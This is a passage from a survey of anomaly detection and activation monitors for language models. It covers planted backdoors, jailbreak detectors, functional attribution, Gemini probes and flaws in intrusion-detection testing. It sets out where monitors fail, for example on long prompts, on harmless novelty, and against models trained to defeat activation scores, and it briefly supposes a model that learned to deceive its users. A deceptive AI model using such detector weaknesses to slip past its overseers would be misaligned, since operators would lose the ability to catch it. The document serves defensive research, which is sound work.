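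The local outlier factor deals with this by comparing how densely trusted examples surround a new case with how densely they surround its neighbours. A simplified version divides the new case's average distance to its nearest trusted examples by those examples' average distance to their own neighbours. A score near 1 is ordinary. A case 2 units from its neighbours scores 4 if they are 0.5 units apart, but 1 if they are 2 units apart. Unlike the Mahalanobis distance, this method requires storing all the trusted activations and searching them for each new case.

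A third score counts the sparse autoencoder features that are active in the new case but weren't active in any trusted example. If a conversation activates 60 features, and 56 of them also appeared in the trusted set, it scores 4. Familiar features in a new combination don't add to the score. Missing features aren't counted either, so a jailbreak that works by suppressing features wouldn't raise it.

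### Scoring one case or a whole batch

An online detector learns only from the trusted set and scores each new case separately. An offline detector also learns from an unlabelled batch of new cases. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested both kinds in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They compare the offline setting to gradually reducing a problem by collecting examples of it, and the online setting to having to catch a high-stakes problem the first time it occurs.

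A detector can use a batch of new cases to find the directions worth checking. The best offline method in Johnston and colleagues' tests, called quantum entropy, rescales the activations so that the trusted examples have a variance of 1 in every direction. It then gives more weight to directions in which the new batch varies more than that. If half of the batch has moved four standard deviations in one direction, the variance in that direction rises from 1 to 5. If only one case in 100 has moved that far, the variance rises to just 1.16, which is much harder to find among thousands of directions, and the tests did not include batches in which bad cases were rare.

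The advantage also depends on bad cases resembling each other. A batch may not help if every anomaly is of a new type, according to *mad research update*, an earlier report on the same project by EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group.

### The Alice and Bob experiments

Johnston and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer questions as well as they could when the prompt contained one of 16 "Alice-like" names. When it contained one of 16 "Bob-like" names, the models were trained to use a faulty heuristic that sometimes still gives the right answer. The detector had to flag the Bob cases after learning only from Alice cases.

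The trusted set came from the easiest quarter of the questions and the test set from the hardest quarter. This split imitates a situation where people can check a model's work on easy questions but not on hard ones. The test prompts also used names that weren't in the trusted set, because detectors might otherwise succeed just by recognising the name.

On average, the detectors did clearly better than guessing but made many mistakes. The Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.82 on Mistral and 0.74 on Llama. The local outlier factor did slightly better, with 0.85 and 0.76. Counting unseen autoencoder features gave 0.74 on Llama. Quantum entropy, which uses the whole test batch, reached 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama.

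These averages hide large differences between tasks. The next table gives the average AUROC over all detectors and the highest any detector reached.

| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
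| Hemisphere of a city | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Science questions (SciQ) | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

Subtraction and modular addition gave similar results to the other arithmetic tasks. At least one detector was perfect or nearly perfect on arithmetic for both models. On Llama, the average detector did little or no better than guessing on the other five tasks.

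The detectors did badly on Llama partly because, on the hemisphere, sentence and science tasks, it hadn't learned to treat the two groups of names differently in the test questions, so there was little to detect. But they also did badly on city populations and sentiment, where Llama had learned to treat the groups differently. On city populations, the best detector reached 0.99 on Mistral and only 0.58 on Llama. Llama is the more capable model, but two models are too few to show whether detection gets harder as models improve.

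The "best" columns are also optimistic, because an operator with no labelled bad cases can't tell which detector is best. On Mistral's sentence task, the Mahalanobis distance on activations averaged 0.55 over the layers, while another detector reached 0.96. The choice of layer also matters. In EleutherAI's earlier report, the Mahalanobis distance on city populations had an average AUROC of 0.64 over single layers, and combining the scores from all layers gave 1.00.

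The detector that reached 0.96 used attribution, which estimates how much the model's yes-or-no answer would change if parts of the model were disabled. Attribution is closer to Christiano's idea than a distance between activations is, because it concerns what caused the answer. But its advantage was limited to some tasks, and according to *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update*, a forum summary of EleutherAI's work, none of the mechanistic methods consistently beat methods that used only activations.

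The detectors' performance depended heavily on how far apart the Alice and Bob activations were. None did well when the difference between the two groups' averages was very small compared with their spread. Although the detectors were trained without Bob examples, they could succeed only if Bob's reasoning measurably changed the activations.

The Mahalanobis distance on Mistral had an AUROC of 0.83 on questions where Alice and Bob would give the same answer, and 0.79 where their answers differed. The first result is encouraging for mechanistic anomaly detection because a monitor that compared only the answers could not have detected anomalies on those questions. However, some of the performance may come from the names in the prompt rather than the reasoning.

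Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector was effective across all models and tasks. They think the methods may be useful where the stakes are low, but high-stakes uses will probably require better detectors and tests. Their tasks were simple and artificial, and they warn that the detectors could do no better than chance on real tasks.

### Harmless novelty

Abnormal use of a system isn't necessarily an exploit, even if Denning was right that exploiting a system requires using it abnormally. A conversation in a new language, on a new topic or about an unfamiliar file format can change a model's activations a great deal without anything being wrong.

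The Mahalanobis distance does not distinguish directions that matter from those that don't. In EleutherAI's plots for questions about city populations, the activations at layer 16 of Mistral varied most along a direction that separated Alice cases from Bob cases. The next direction separated the harmless test questions from the trusted ones. EleutherAI suggests that this second direction may track city size, since questions about smaller cities counted as harder.

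Harmless changes can easily score higher than harmful ones. Suppose a new topic moves an activation by one standard deviation in each of 200 of its 4,096 directions, while an attack moves it by five standard deviations in a single direction. The new topic adds 200 to the squared distance and the attack adds 25, so any threshold low enough to catch the attack would also flag the new topic.

Anomaly scores can even be higher for harmless cases than for bad ones. In the science questions, the correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy examples and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance averaged an AUROC of 0.46, slightly worse than chance. The change in answers may well be part of the reason.

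The builder can add more topics and languages to the trusted set, but this widens the definition of normal. In the two-number example above, the point (0, 2) scored 4. If new harmless examples raised the second variance from 0.25 to 4, the point would score only 1, and an attack there would no longer stand out. A larger trusted set is also harder to check for bad examples.

Even a detector that could identify the reason behind every output would have trouble with behaviour that is new but harmless. Suppose the trusted examples include no attempts to steal the diamond, and the model then finds a way to stop a thief. The diamond stays on camera for a reason that never occurred in training, as it also does when someone tampers with the camera. ARC worried that anomaly detection might "work too well" and flag the defence as readily as the tampering.

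ARC's possible solution is to use several sensors. If the diamond also sits on a pressure plate and the defence works, the diamond's presence explains both the camera image and the plate's reading. A thief would have to fake each one separately. The detector could check whether the sensors still agree because of a shared cause, and ignore what happened before that cause. ARC had mostly postponed this idea until it had a working definition of an explanation. It also thought that giving every unfamiliar case extra oversight might be enough for some uses.

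### Detectors for jailbreaks, hallucinations and backdoors

Many recent papers describe jailbreaks and other failures as abnormal hidden states (another name for activations), but only some of their detectors learn from normal examples alone.

*Exposing the Ghost in the Transformer* (Zhou et al., 2025) presents a detector of "abnormal behaviors" that uses a separate classifier for each problem, trained on labelled normal and abnormal examples. The detector is therefore a probe, and its accuracy is evidence for signatures, not for anomaly detection. Its average accuracy was 98.5% on jailbreaks, 94.7% on backdoors and 83.4% on hallucinations (false or irrelevant statements by the model). The jailbreak classifier was trained on 400 attacks of four kinds and tested on new examples of the same four kinds.

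One of their measurements also seems to conflict with the subtle changes reported in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*. In one attention layer of Llama 2, attack prompts activated 13.2 times as many neurons as normal prompts did. These attacks came from GCG, which adds an optimised string to a harmful request. The string usually looks like gibberish, which may explain why the activations were so unusual. A jailbreak in fluent English might change activations much less.

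*TrajGuard* combines a model of normal with a model of harmful requests. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrajGuard*, used 8,000 harmless and 10,000 malicious instructions to define two regions of activations. As the model writes its answer, the detector computes

risk = distance from harmless − distance from malicious

It averages this over recent tokens and the chosen layers, and if the result stays above a threshold for three steps in a row, a language model checks the text. The whole system had an average defence rate of 95% over 12 kinds of jailbreak, with a false positive rate below 1.5%. Liu and colleagues found that the activations for jailbreak prompts often overlapped with those for harmless prompts at first, and moved towards the malicious region as the model wrote its answer. On Llama 2 this took more than 37 tokens.

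*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) also measures distances from known safe and known unsafe examples, but in the activations of a separate guardrail model. It flags an input as unfamiliar if the smaller of the two distances is large. Some hypothetical distances show how much the choice of formula matters.

| Case | Distance from harmless | Distance from harmful | TrajGuard's difference | AdaptiveGuard's minimum |
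|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | 2 | 9 | −7 | 2 |
| Familiar attack | 9 | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| Harmless request on a new topic | 9 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| New kind of attack | 9 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

A pure anomaly detector would use only the distance from harmless examples, so it would flag the last three cases. TrajGuard's difference gives the new topic a low score, which avoids a false alarm, but it gives the new attack the same score. AdaptiveGuard's minimum flags both and leaves familiar attacks to the guardrail's own classification. No formula based on these two distances can separate the new topic from the new attack. TrajGuard can still catch a new jailbreak if the resulting answer resembles a familiar harm.

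*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) is the clearest example of pure anomaly detection among these papers. Its detector, MTK, keeps a fixed bank of harmless prompts. For each new prompt, it finds the nearest harmless ones and records how their ranking by closeness changes from layer to layer. An outlier detector trained only on harmless prompts then flags unusual sequences of ranks.

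The paper tested MTK on four language models and ten kinds of jailbreak, and compared it with seven other defences. MTK had the best AUROC in 31 of the 40 combinations of model and jailbreak. On Llama 2, it caught 95% of jailbreaks with a false positive rate of 5% on ordinary prompts. On Vicuna-7B, it still caught 85% of attacks designed to evade it. These results are much better than Johnston and colleagues' averages for Llama, but the task was different. A jailbreak has to get past a model's safety training, and this may change the model's processing more than a switch from a correct method to a faulty one does.

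MTK's false positive rate was 2% on "pseudo-malicious" prompts, which are harmless but resemble attacks. Using ranks may also help with unfamiliar topics, because a prompt can be far from every harmless example without changing which ones are closest. But pseudo-malicious prompts may still be on familiar topics, so the 2% is weak evidence about how MTK would handle a new subject or language.

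## Checking whether trusted examples explain an output

The scores in the previous section all come from activations. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (ICML 2026), Hugo Lyons Keenan, Christopher Leckie and Sarah Erfani propose a score that doesn't use them. They make many small changes to the model's weights, which are set in training and stay the same for every input, and check whether those changes affect a new case and the trusted cases similarly. If they do, the new output probably depends on the same parts of the model as the trusted ones.

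### From weight samples to a score

The score is based on the model's loss, which is higher when the model finds an answer less probable. The loss is the negative logarithm of each token's probability, averaged over the answer's tokens. A loss of 0.1 corresponds to a probability of about 90% per token, and a loss of 0.8 to about 45%. The new case has no labelled correct answer, so the detector computes the loss on the answer the model gave.

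The detector then takes a random walk through the weights close to the trained ones. Each step is

new weights = old weights − (ε/2) × [b × gradient + γ × (old weights − trained weights)] + noise

The gradient is the direction in which the loss on a batch of ordinary examples rises fastest, so moving against it keeps the model performing well on such examples. These examples are separate from the trusted set. The γ term pulls the weights back towards their trained values, and the noise moves them randomly. The constant ε sets the step size, b sets the strength of the gradient term, and γ sets the strength of the pull towards the trained values.

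At every step, the detector records the loss on each trusted case and on the model's answer to the new case. Each case ends up with a list of losses, called a loss trace. The score is the average correlation between the new case's trace and the trusted traces:

score(x) = [corr(ℓ₁, ℓₓ) + corr(ℓ₂, ℓₓ) + … + corr(ℓₙ, ℓₓ)] / n

ℓₓ is the new case's trace, and ℓ₁ to ℓₙ are the traces of the n trusted cases. A correlation of 1 means two traces rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. A low score raises an alert.

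This invented example has two trusted cases and four weight samples.

| | Trusted A | Trusted B | Ordinary new case | Backdoored new case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, sample 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Loss, sample 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Loss, sample 3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Loss, sample 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Correlation with A | | | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| Correlation with B | | | 0.80 | 0.18 |
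| Score | | | 0.90 | 0.13 |

The ordinary case's losses are twice as large as A's, but they rise and fall with A's. The second weight sample slightly raises the loss on both trusted cases but makes the backdoored answer more likely.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues use correlation instead of covariance because losses on anomalous cases tend to vary more, which inflates covariance. If the backdoored case's losses varied ten times as much, its covariance would equal the ordinary case's with A and exceed it with B, but its correlations would stay at 0.09 and 0.18.

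The method adapts influence functions, a statistical tool for estimating how a model's behaviour would change if one training example counted for slightly more or less. The classical version requires inverting a huge matrix of second derivatives, which for neural networks usually has no inverse. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025) replaces this step with the covariance of losses over nearby weights. In Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, the paper reports strong correlations between words and their translations, such as "She" and the French "elle", so the correlations reflect more than shared spelling.

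There is also some evidence that separate mechanisms produce unrelated losses. Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, trained a small network to do addition and division with remainders, using different symbols for each. Losses on two problems of the same type often moved together, but the covariance between losses on an addition problem and a division problem was close to zero. They had no independent proof that the network used separate mechanisms, but the result is what one would expect if it did.

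The same result implies that a trusted set containing only additions would make every division look anomalous, even though division is legitimate. Even a trusted set that covers everything can give low scores, because the detector takes an average. If a new case has a correlation of 0.8 with a tenth of the trusted cases and 0 with the rest, its score is only 0.08. For image classifiers, Lyons Keenan and colleagues can avoid this by averaging within each class of image and keeping the highest result. Conversations with a language model don't come in ready-made classes, so for those they use the plain average. It probably helps that all conversations share some general language processing.

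### Sharp and flat directions

A hidden mechanism such as a backdoor should respond differently from normal behaviour to changes in the weights. In some directions, called sharp, a small change quickly raises the loss on trusted cases, while in others, called flat, it barely matters. A backdoor has to leave normal behaviour intact, or ordinary testing would expose it, so Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue that it must sit mostly in flat directions. The loss on trusted cases then follows the walk's movements in sharp directions, while the loss on a backdoored answer follows those in flat directions.

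Near the trained weights, the covariance of two losses is approximately

g₁h₁/(βλ₁ + γ) + g₂h₂/(βλ₂ + γ) + …

with one term for each direction. The g's and h's are the slopes of the two losses, and each λ is the curvature of the trusted loss, which is large in sharp directions. β sets how strongly the loss on ordinary examples restrains the walk. If every direction affects only one of the two losses, every term is zero and so is the covariance.

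Detection can still work when trusted and backdoored cases depend on some of the same directions, because the walk moves further in flat directions. Suppose the walk's variance is 0.1 in one sharp direction and 1 in one flat direction. A trusted case depends only on the sharp direction, and a backdoored case depends equally on both. The correlation between the two cases is 0.1/√(0.1 × 1.1), or about 0.30. It would be 0.71 if the variances were equal.

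The argument is only approximate, because the formula assumes that the loss curves upwards in every direction around the trained weights, like a bowl, and in real networks it doesn't. Lyons Keenan and colleagues acknowledge this and offer the formula as geometric intuition. They tested it on an image network with about 12,500 weights, small enough to compute every direction. The 208 sharpest directions accounted for 90% of the squared slope for clean images, compared with 1,605 for backdoored images. But 1,605 is still only about 13% of all directions, so the backdoor was far from confined to the flattest ones. Their condition for successful detection requires a certain quantity to exceed 1, and here it was 1.15. They haven't made the same check on a large model.

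The random walk is another weak point. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) explains that existing proofs that such walks sample weights correctly rely on assumptions neural networks probably violate. The paper also tested the walks on simplified networks where the right answer is known, and found that they recover useful local information. The largest of those networks had about 100 million weights, a small fraction of the size of the language models below. Kreer and colleagues add that nobody has a rigorous way to choose settings such as β and γ, although these partly define what the score measures.

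*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) independently supports the link between flat directions and narrow mechanisms. When the team removed low-curvature components from three layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model, the model kept 95% to 106% of its original performance on logical reasoning, but only 3% to 16% of its ability to recite memorised text. So specialised behaviour seems to rely on directions that matter little on average.

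This applies to harmless behaviour too. The edited model kept only 66% to 74% of its performance in mathematics and 74% to 86% in recalling facts, and recall of rare facts fell most. If hidden mechanisms stand out because they use flat directions, a correct answer to an obscure question might also stand out. Merullo and colleagues weren't studying anomaly detectors, so this is a guess, but it would be easy to test.

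### Results on planted backdoors

Models with naturally occurring hidden mechanisms are hard to obtain, so Lyons Keenan and colleagues planted backdoors in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, open models from Google and Meta. The simple backdoor makes the model reply with a fixed hostile phrase whenever a particular tag appears in the prompt. The contextual backdoor produces the same phrase when a biography in the prompt indicates that the user is a software engineer, which the model has to infer because no fixed string marks it.

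The detector used 313 trusted prompts and 1,000 weight samples. The table compares its AUROC with those of the Mahalanobis distance and the best of four activation-based detectors, a group that includes the Mahalanobis distance.

| Backdoor and model | Training examples | Mahalanobis | Best activation-based | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, Gemma | 1,024 | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
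| Simple, Gemma | 4,096 | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Simple, Llama | 1,024 | 0.790 | 0.825 | 0.987 |
| Simple, Llama | 4,096 | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Contextual, Gemma | 16,384 | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |

On the simple backdoor, the activation-based detectors did nearly as well as functional attribution once the model had learned the backdoor thoroughly. The gap was much larger on the contextual backdoor, where the Mahalanobis distance did only slightly better than guessing. A model can also be deliberately trained to make activation-based scores unreliable, but functional attribution still had an AUROC of 1.000 on a Gemma model trained this way. That training didn't target functional attribution, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work against an attacker trying to evade it.

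These results are excellent, but the task may be easier than it looks. A backdoored answer is always the same short hostile phrase, while ordinary answers are helpful replies on many subjects. The score depends on the loss on the model's answer, so it could reflect an unusual answer as much as an unusual mechanism. A plain text filter would catch the phrase every time. The tests also left out triggered prompts that failed to activate the backdoor, which were about half of all triggered prompts for Llama after 1,024 examples.

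An experiment on EleutherAI's Alice and Bob models avoids this problem, because both characters answer only "True" or "False". The detector separated Bob's additions from Alice's perfectly. However, this version also used correlations among the test cases, so it was an offline detector, and the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones. Some of Johnston and colleagues' activation-based detectors were already perfect or nearly perfect on addition, even with harder test questions. Testing functional attribution on their sentiment and science questions would be more informative, because the older detectors did badly on those.

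The experiments used 313 clean test prompts, which is too few to establish a false positive rate much below 1%. Lyons Keenan and colleagues report only AUROC for language models.

The image experiments cover a broader set of 25 combinations of dataset and attack. The rating combines how well a defence blocks the attack with how much accuracy it preserves on clean images, and 0.5 means no benefit. The best version that scores cases one at a time averaged 0.93, against 0.83 for the best existing defence. When only 0.1% of the training images carried the trigger, the scores were much closer, at 0.63 and 0.59.

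A modified version of the detector also recognised images from unfamiliar datasets, with AUROCs between 0.80 and 0.90. The paper counts this as a success, and for some purposes it is. But functional attribution still has the problem of harmless novelty, because the images were harmless and an operator looking for attacks would see them as false alarms.

### Computing time and the trusted set

Scoring a case on one H100, a powerful data-centre chip, took about 12 seconds for Gemma and 26 seconds for Llama. The activation-based detectors took about 0.1 seconds on Gemma. This method is slower because each of its 1,000 weight samples requires running the model again on every case, plus a gradient computation to take the next step. On an image model, 250 samples worked nearly as well. If that holds for language models, the times would fall to about 3 and 6.5 seconds.

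Even these figures depend on many cases sharing one walk. The 12 seconds is an average over 939 prompts that went through the same 1,000 weight samples together. To score a single conversation as it arrives, an operator would have to repeat the walk or store the sampled weights. At two bytes per weight, 1,000 copies of a model with 2 billion weights would take about 4 terabytes. Lyons Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest the method as a second check on cases already flagged by a detector that needs less compute.

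The operator also needs trusted examples that the model handles by normal means. Verifying this is harder than verifying that the model's answers are correct, as in Christiano's diamond example. If some trusted examples involve the hidden mechanism, new cases that use it will correlate with them and look more normal.

On an image model, inserting the trigger used in the test set into 5% of the trusted images reduced the AUROC from 0.984 to 0.931. Inserting a different backdoor's trigger instead made almost no difference. Small errors in the trusted set therefore seem tolerable. The set can also be small, since using more than about 250 images brought little further improvement, although a language model that handles many kinds of request may well need more examples.

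A larger uncertainty is whether planted backdoors resemble the problems that matter most. A backdoor is a narrow addition to a model that already works, so it fits the flat-direction argument well. But a model that learned to deceive its users during training might use the same knowledge and planning for deception as for honest work. Its deceptive answers could then correlate strongly with trusted ones, and the detector would miss them.

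### Later evidence on influence functions

There seems to be no independent replication or direct critique of the detector yet. Research on influence functions gives some reasons for caution, though most of it concerns their usual purpose, tracing behaviour back to training data. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that they performed poorly in most of the settings it tested.

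Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) ran a more careful test in *Under the Influence*. They trained GPT-2-type models with and without the examples that taught a particular fact or grammatical pattern, then checked whether influence scores pointed to those examples. The highest-scoring examples were relevant on average, but they didn't always contain the fact or pattern itself. A score can be high because two texts share some other feature. An anomaly detector that uses these scores could therefore classify a backdoored case as normal because its wording or format matches the trusted cases.

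Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, tried to locate the harmful examples in a language model's training data, but the attempt failed a held-out test. Neither this result nor the one from Sindlinger and colleagues applies directly here. Sindlinger and colleagues used other ways of estimating influence, and picking out individual training examples is probably harder than noticing that a case has little in common with 313 trusted ones.

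The scores are also specific to one version of a model. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) tracks Bayesian influence during training but compares scores only within a single checkpoint (a saved version of the weights), because the region the walk explores changes with the weights. An operator who updates the model should therefore expect to rerun the walk on the trusted set and choose a new threshold.

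## How detectors are tested, and why results can mislead

Almost every detection rate so far comes from cases that researchers created for testing, such as planted backdoors or conversations written by a language model. Intrusion detection researchers have also relied on artificial cases. Their best-known tests, in 1998 and 1999, showed that detection fell sharply on unfamiliar attacks, but the false alarm figures from those tests are much harder to trust.

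### A simulated air force base

MIT's Lincoln Laboratory ran both evaluations for DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. Lippmann, Fried and colleagues explain in *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems* why the team didn't use real traffic. Recording a working network under attack would have exposed private data and could have damaged the network. Removing the private data would have meant examining every email, file transfer and web session.

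The team simulated a small air force base on an isolated network. Programs imitated secretaries, programmers and managers sending email, browsing the web and logging in to remote machines. Some of the emails were random text that matched the word and word-pair frequencies of about 10,000 real messages. The team inserted more than 300 attacks of 38 types into this traffic. Six research groups tuned their systems on seven weeks of data with the attacks labelled, then ran them on two weeks of unlabelled data.

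At 10 false alarms a day, the best systems detected between 63% and 93% of familiar types of attack, depending on the category. They detected fewer than 25% of new attacks in two of the four categories: attacks that disrupt a service and attacks that give an outsider access to a machine. In the other two categories, the new attacks worked much like the old ones, and the systems detected them almost as well. Most systems missed a variant of one known attack that differed only in downloading smaller files.

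On a narrower task, one anomaly detector caught all 22 attacks in which a user of a Solaris machine (a type of Unix computer) gained administrator rights, with slightly more than 10 false alarms a day. Two systems with hand-written rules caught 77% and 91% of these attacks, with less than one false alarm a day.

The second evaluation concentrated on new attacks. In *The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*, Lippmann, Haines and colleagues took the best system in each category and again allowed 10 false alarms a day. The average detection rate was 72% for old attacks and 19% for new ones. Ten of the 58 attack types escaped every system. The 19% is a rough figure because only 45 attacks counted as new in this comparison, but the drop is too large to be due to chance. The scoring was also generous, because it ignored attacks that a system wasn't designed to detect.

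Some systems missed attacks because no rule existed for them, or because the rule for an old attack didn't cover a new version. Others didn't monitor the protocol the attack used. An activation monitor could similarly miss an attack if it reads the wrong layer.

### What the simulation left out

In *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, McHugh (2000) objected that nobody had shown that simulated traffic causes as many false alarms as real traffic. Lincoln Laboratory described its simulated traffic as similar to that of air force bases but published few measurements to support this. McHugh also found no sign that the simulation included the harmless oddities common in real internet traffic, such as sudden floods of packets from badly written software, or data that changes when a machine sends it again.

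The simulated network also carried very little traffic. It was supposed to represent hundreds of workstations, but on the four days that McHugh checked, it carried between 9 and 51 kilobits per second. A single university building with about 100 workstations averaged about 500. If false alarms rise in proportion to traffic, a system that raises 10 a day at 50 kilobits per second would raise 100 a day in that building. Lippmann and colleagues themselves thought that low, steady traffic partly explained the low false alarm rates in 1999.

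The attacks were also unrealistic. The four categories contained broadly similar numbers of attacks, whereas in practice scans for weaknesses were by far the most common. An overall detection rate therefore applied only to Lincoln Laboratory's mix of attacks. Apart from scans, the attacks hit only a handful of machines. A developer who noticed this could have reduced false alarms by ignoring the other machines, although McHugh didn't accuse anyone of doing so.

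McHugh left open whether these flaws had changed the results. He argued that the evaluators had to show that the flaws hadn't, perhaps with a pilot study. He also acknowledged that he knew of no other large-scale attempt at an objective comparison.

Other researchers used the data widely. By the time of the second evaluation, more than 90 sites had downloaded at least part of the 1998 data. The KDD Cup 99, a contest at a data mining conference, used a processed portion of it. According to Lippmann and colleagues, the 24 participants achieved high performance on "a constrained intrusion detection task". The contest data came from the same simulated traffic and had the same flaws.

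It also created a counting problem by treating each connection as a separate record. On one day of the 1998 training data, the network log had 4,341 web connections and 527,848 packets of the type used in a flooding attack called smurf. Lincoln Laboratory counted a flood as one attack, but if every packet counts separately, a detector can get an excellent score by recognising one flood and little else.

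### Flaws in published research

Sommer and Paxson extended this criticism to machine learning in 2010. Real network traffic is so varied that a threshold chosen in the laboratory may give a quite different balance of detections and false alarms in use. They also described a semantic gap, the difference between finding that activity is unusual and finding that it is an attack. A test hides this gap if the attacks are the only unusual activity in it.

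Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, measured how common such problems were. They reviewed 30 papers from the four leading security conferences, published over ten years, and looked for ten pitfalls. These were the most common:

| Pitfall | What goes wrong | Papers at least partly affected |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling bias | The data don't represent what the detector will meet in use | 90% |
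| Data snooping | Training draws on information that wouldn't be available in practice | 73% |
| Inappropriate threat model | The test leaves out attackers who target the detector itself | Over 50% |
| Lab-only evaluation | The researchers test only in the laboratory and don't discuss practical limits | Over 50% |
| Inappropriate performance measures | The chosen measure hides something important, such as low precision | Over 50% |

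Every paper had passed peer review at one of the best conferences, yet each had at least three of the ten pitfalls. The papers discussed only 22% of the instances of these pitfalls. The percentages are not estimates for the whole field, because the papers were chosen as representative examples.

An experiment by Arp and colleagues shows how misleading an easy test can be. They compared Kitsune, an anomaly detector that computes 115 features for each network packet and passes them through a group of neural networks, with a method that counts packets in a ten-second window and flags any count outside the normal range. The test data came from a small network during an infection by Mirai, a program that takes over internet-connected devices. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the counting method caught 99.6% of the malicious packets and Kitsune caught 88.2%.

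Counting packets worked because the infection sharply changed their number, and because all harmless traffic seemed to stop when the attack began. Success on this recording therefore can't justify a complicated detector. Counting might not work well on a real network, where Mirai would be a tiny part of the traffic. Activation monitors also need to be compared with simple methods, such as a keyword filter or the length of the prompt.

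### The same flaws in tests of activation monitors

Sampling bias is easy to find in tests of activation monitors. GAVEL's main results, for example, come from synthetic conversations that one language model wrote and another checked. Rozenfeld and colleagues found that GAVEL raised far more false alarms on ordinary chatbot conversations.

Using a model to check test data can add a further bias. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) warn that labels produced by language models can look correct and still contain subtle flaws. Removing uncertain cases from the test data doesn't solve this. Arp and colleagues count it as a separate pitfall, because the detector will meet such cases in use. If a checking model keeps only conversations that are clearly misuse or clearly harmless, it probably removes the ones that are hardest for a monitor to classify.

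In the Alice and Bob experiments, a detector succeeded partly for the wrong reason. Every normal prompt in the original data contained the name Alice and every abnormal one contained Bob, so a detector could do well by noticing that the name had changed. When Johnston and colleagues added more names, the Mahalanobis distance detector on Mistral did the same or worse on every task except modular addition, and much worse on many of them.

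Arp and colleagues call this a spurious correlation. In their example from network security, a detector learns the range of addresses that most of the attacks in its data came from. A spurious correlation is harder to spot in activations, since nobody can look at 4,096 numbers and see a name. A good remedy, which Johnston and colleagues used, is to vary something that shouldn't affect the score and check whether it does.

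Information can also leak from the test set into training. Evertz and colleagues added 20% of a test set to the data used to fine-tune a language model. Its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of bad cases caught, rose by about 0.08 to 0.11, and the increase was roughly proportional to the amount leaked. They didn't test activation monitors, but leakage can affect those in at least two ways. Choosing the layer or threshold that does best on the test set leaks information directly. The monitored model may also have read a public test set during its own training, so its activations on those texts might not be typical.

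Evertz and colleagues also reviewed all 72 papers on language models and security that leading security and software engineering conferences published in 2023 and 2024. Every paper had at least one of nine pitfalls, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the instances of these pitfalls. So the problems that Arp and colleagues described persist in research on language models.

Testing a detector on planted misbehaviour has the same weakness as testing one on Lincoln Laboratory's inserted attacks, and the results could overstate or understate how well it finds faults that arise by accident. A backdoor with one fixed response may be unusually easy to find, as Mirai was in the small network. But whoever plants a backdoor can also hide it deliberately, which could make it harder to find than an accidental fault.

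The evidence suggests that results don't carry over even from one kind of planted behaviour to another. Earlier researchers built probes for backdoored models known as "sleeper agents". Johnston and colleagues tried a similar probe on the Alice and Bob models, which were trained on common misconceptions instead of deception. It separated normal from abnormal cases much less well.

### Probes for Gemini

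In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested what happens when inputs differ from the training data. They trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. The single-message training examples were short, because training on very long prompts takes a lot of computation. The team then tested the probes on prompts close to the model's limit of about a million tokens, in which a harmful request came before, after or among large amounts of computer code.

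| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention (a learned weighted average) | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Maximum over tokens, 20 scores added | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Attention within ten-token windows, then the maximum | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, with long prompts added to training | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

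Two standard designs that worked reasonably well on short prompts were almost useless on long ones. To see why, suppose, with invented numbers, that a harmful request has 50 tokens that score 10 each, and every other token scores −1. The average score is (500 − 50)/100 = 4.5 in a 100-token prompt containing the request, but almost exactly −1 in a 900,000-token prompt containing the same request.

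Taking the maximum avoids this, because the highest score is 10 in both prompts. But a long harmless prompt has hundreds of thousands of chances to produce one high score, much as a long window does in GAVEL. The probe that took the maximum over single tokens caught every long attack but also flagged four out of five harmless prompts.

The design the team chose for further tests averages over ten tokens at a time, then takes the maximum of those averages, so one odd token matters less. It handled long prompts well without training on any. Adding long prompts to the training data gave similar results but made training 22 times as expensive.

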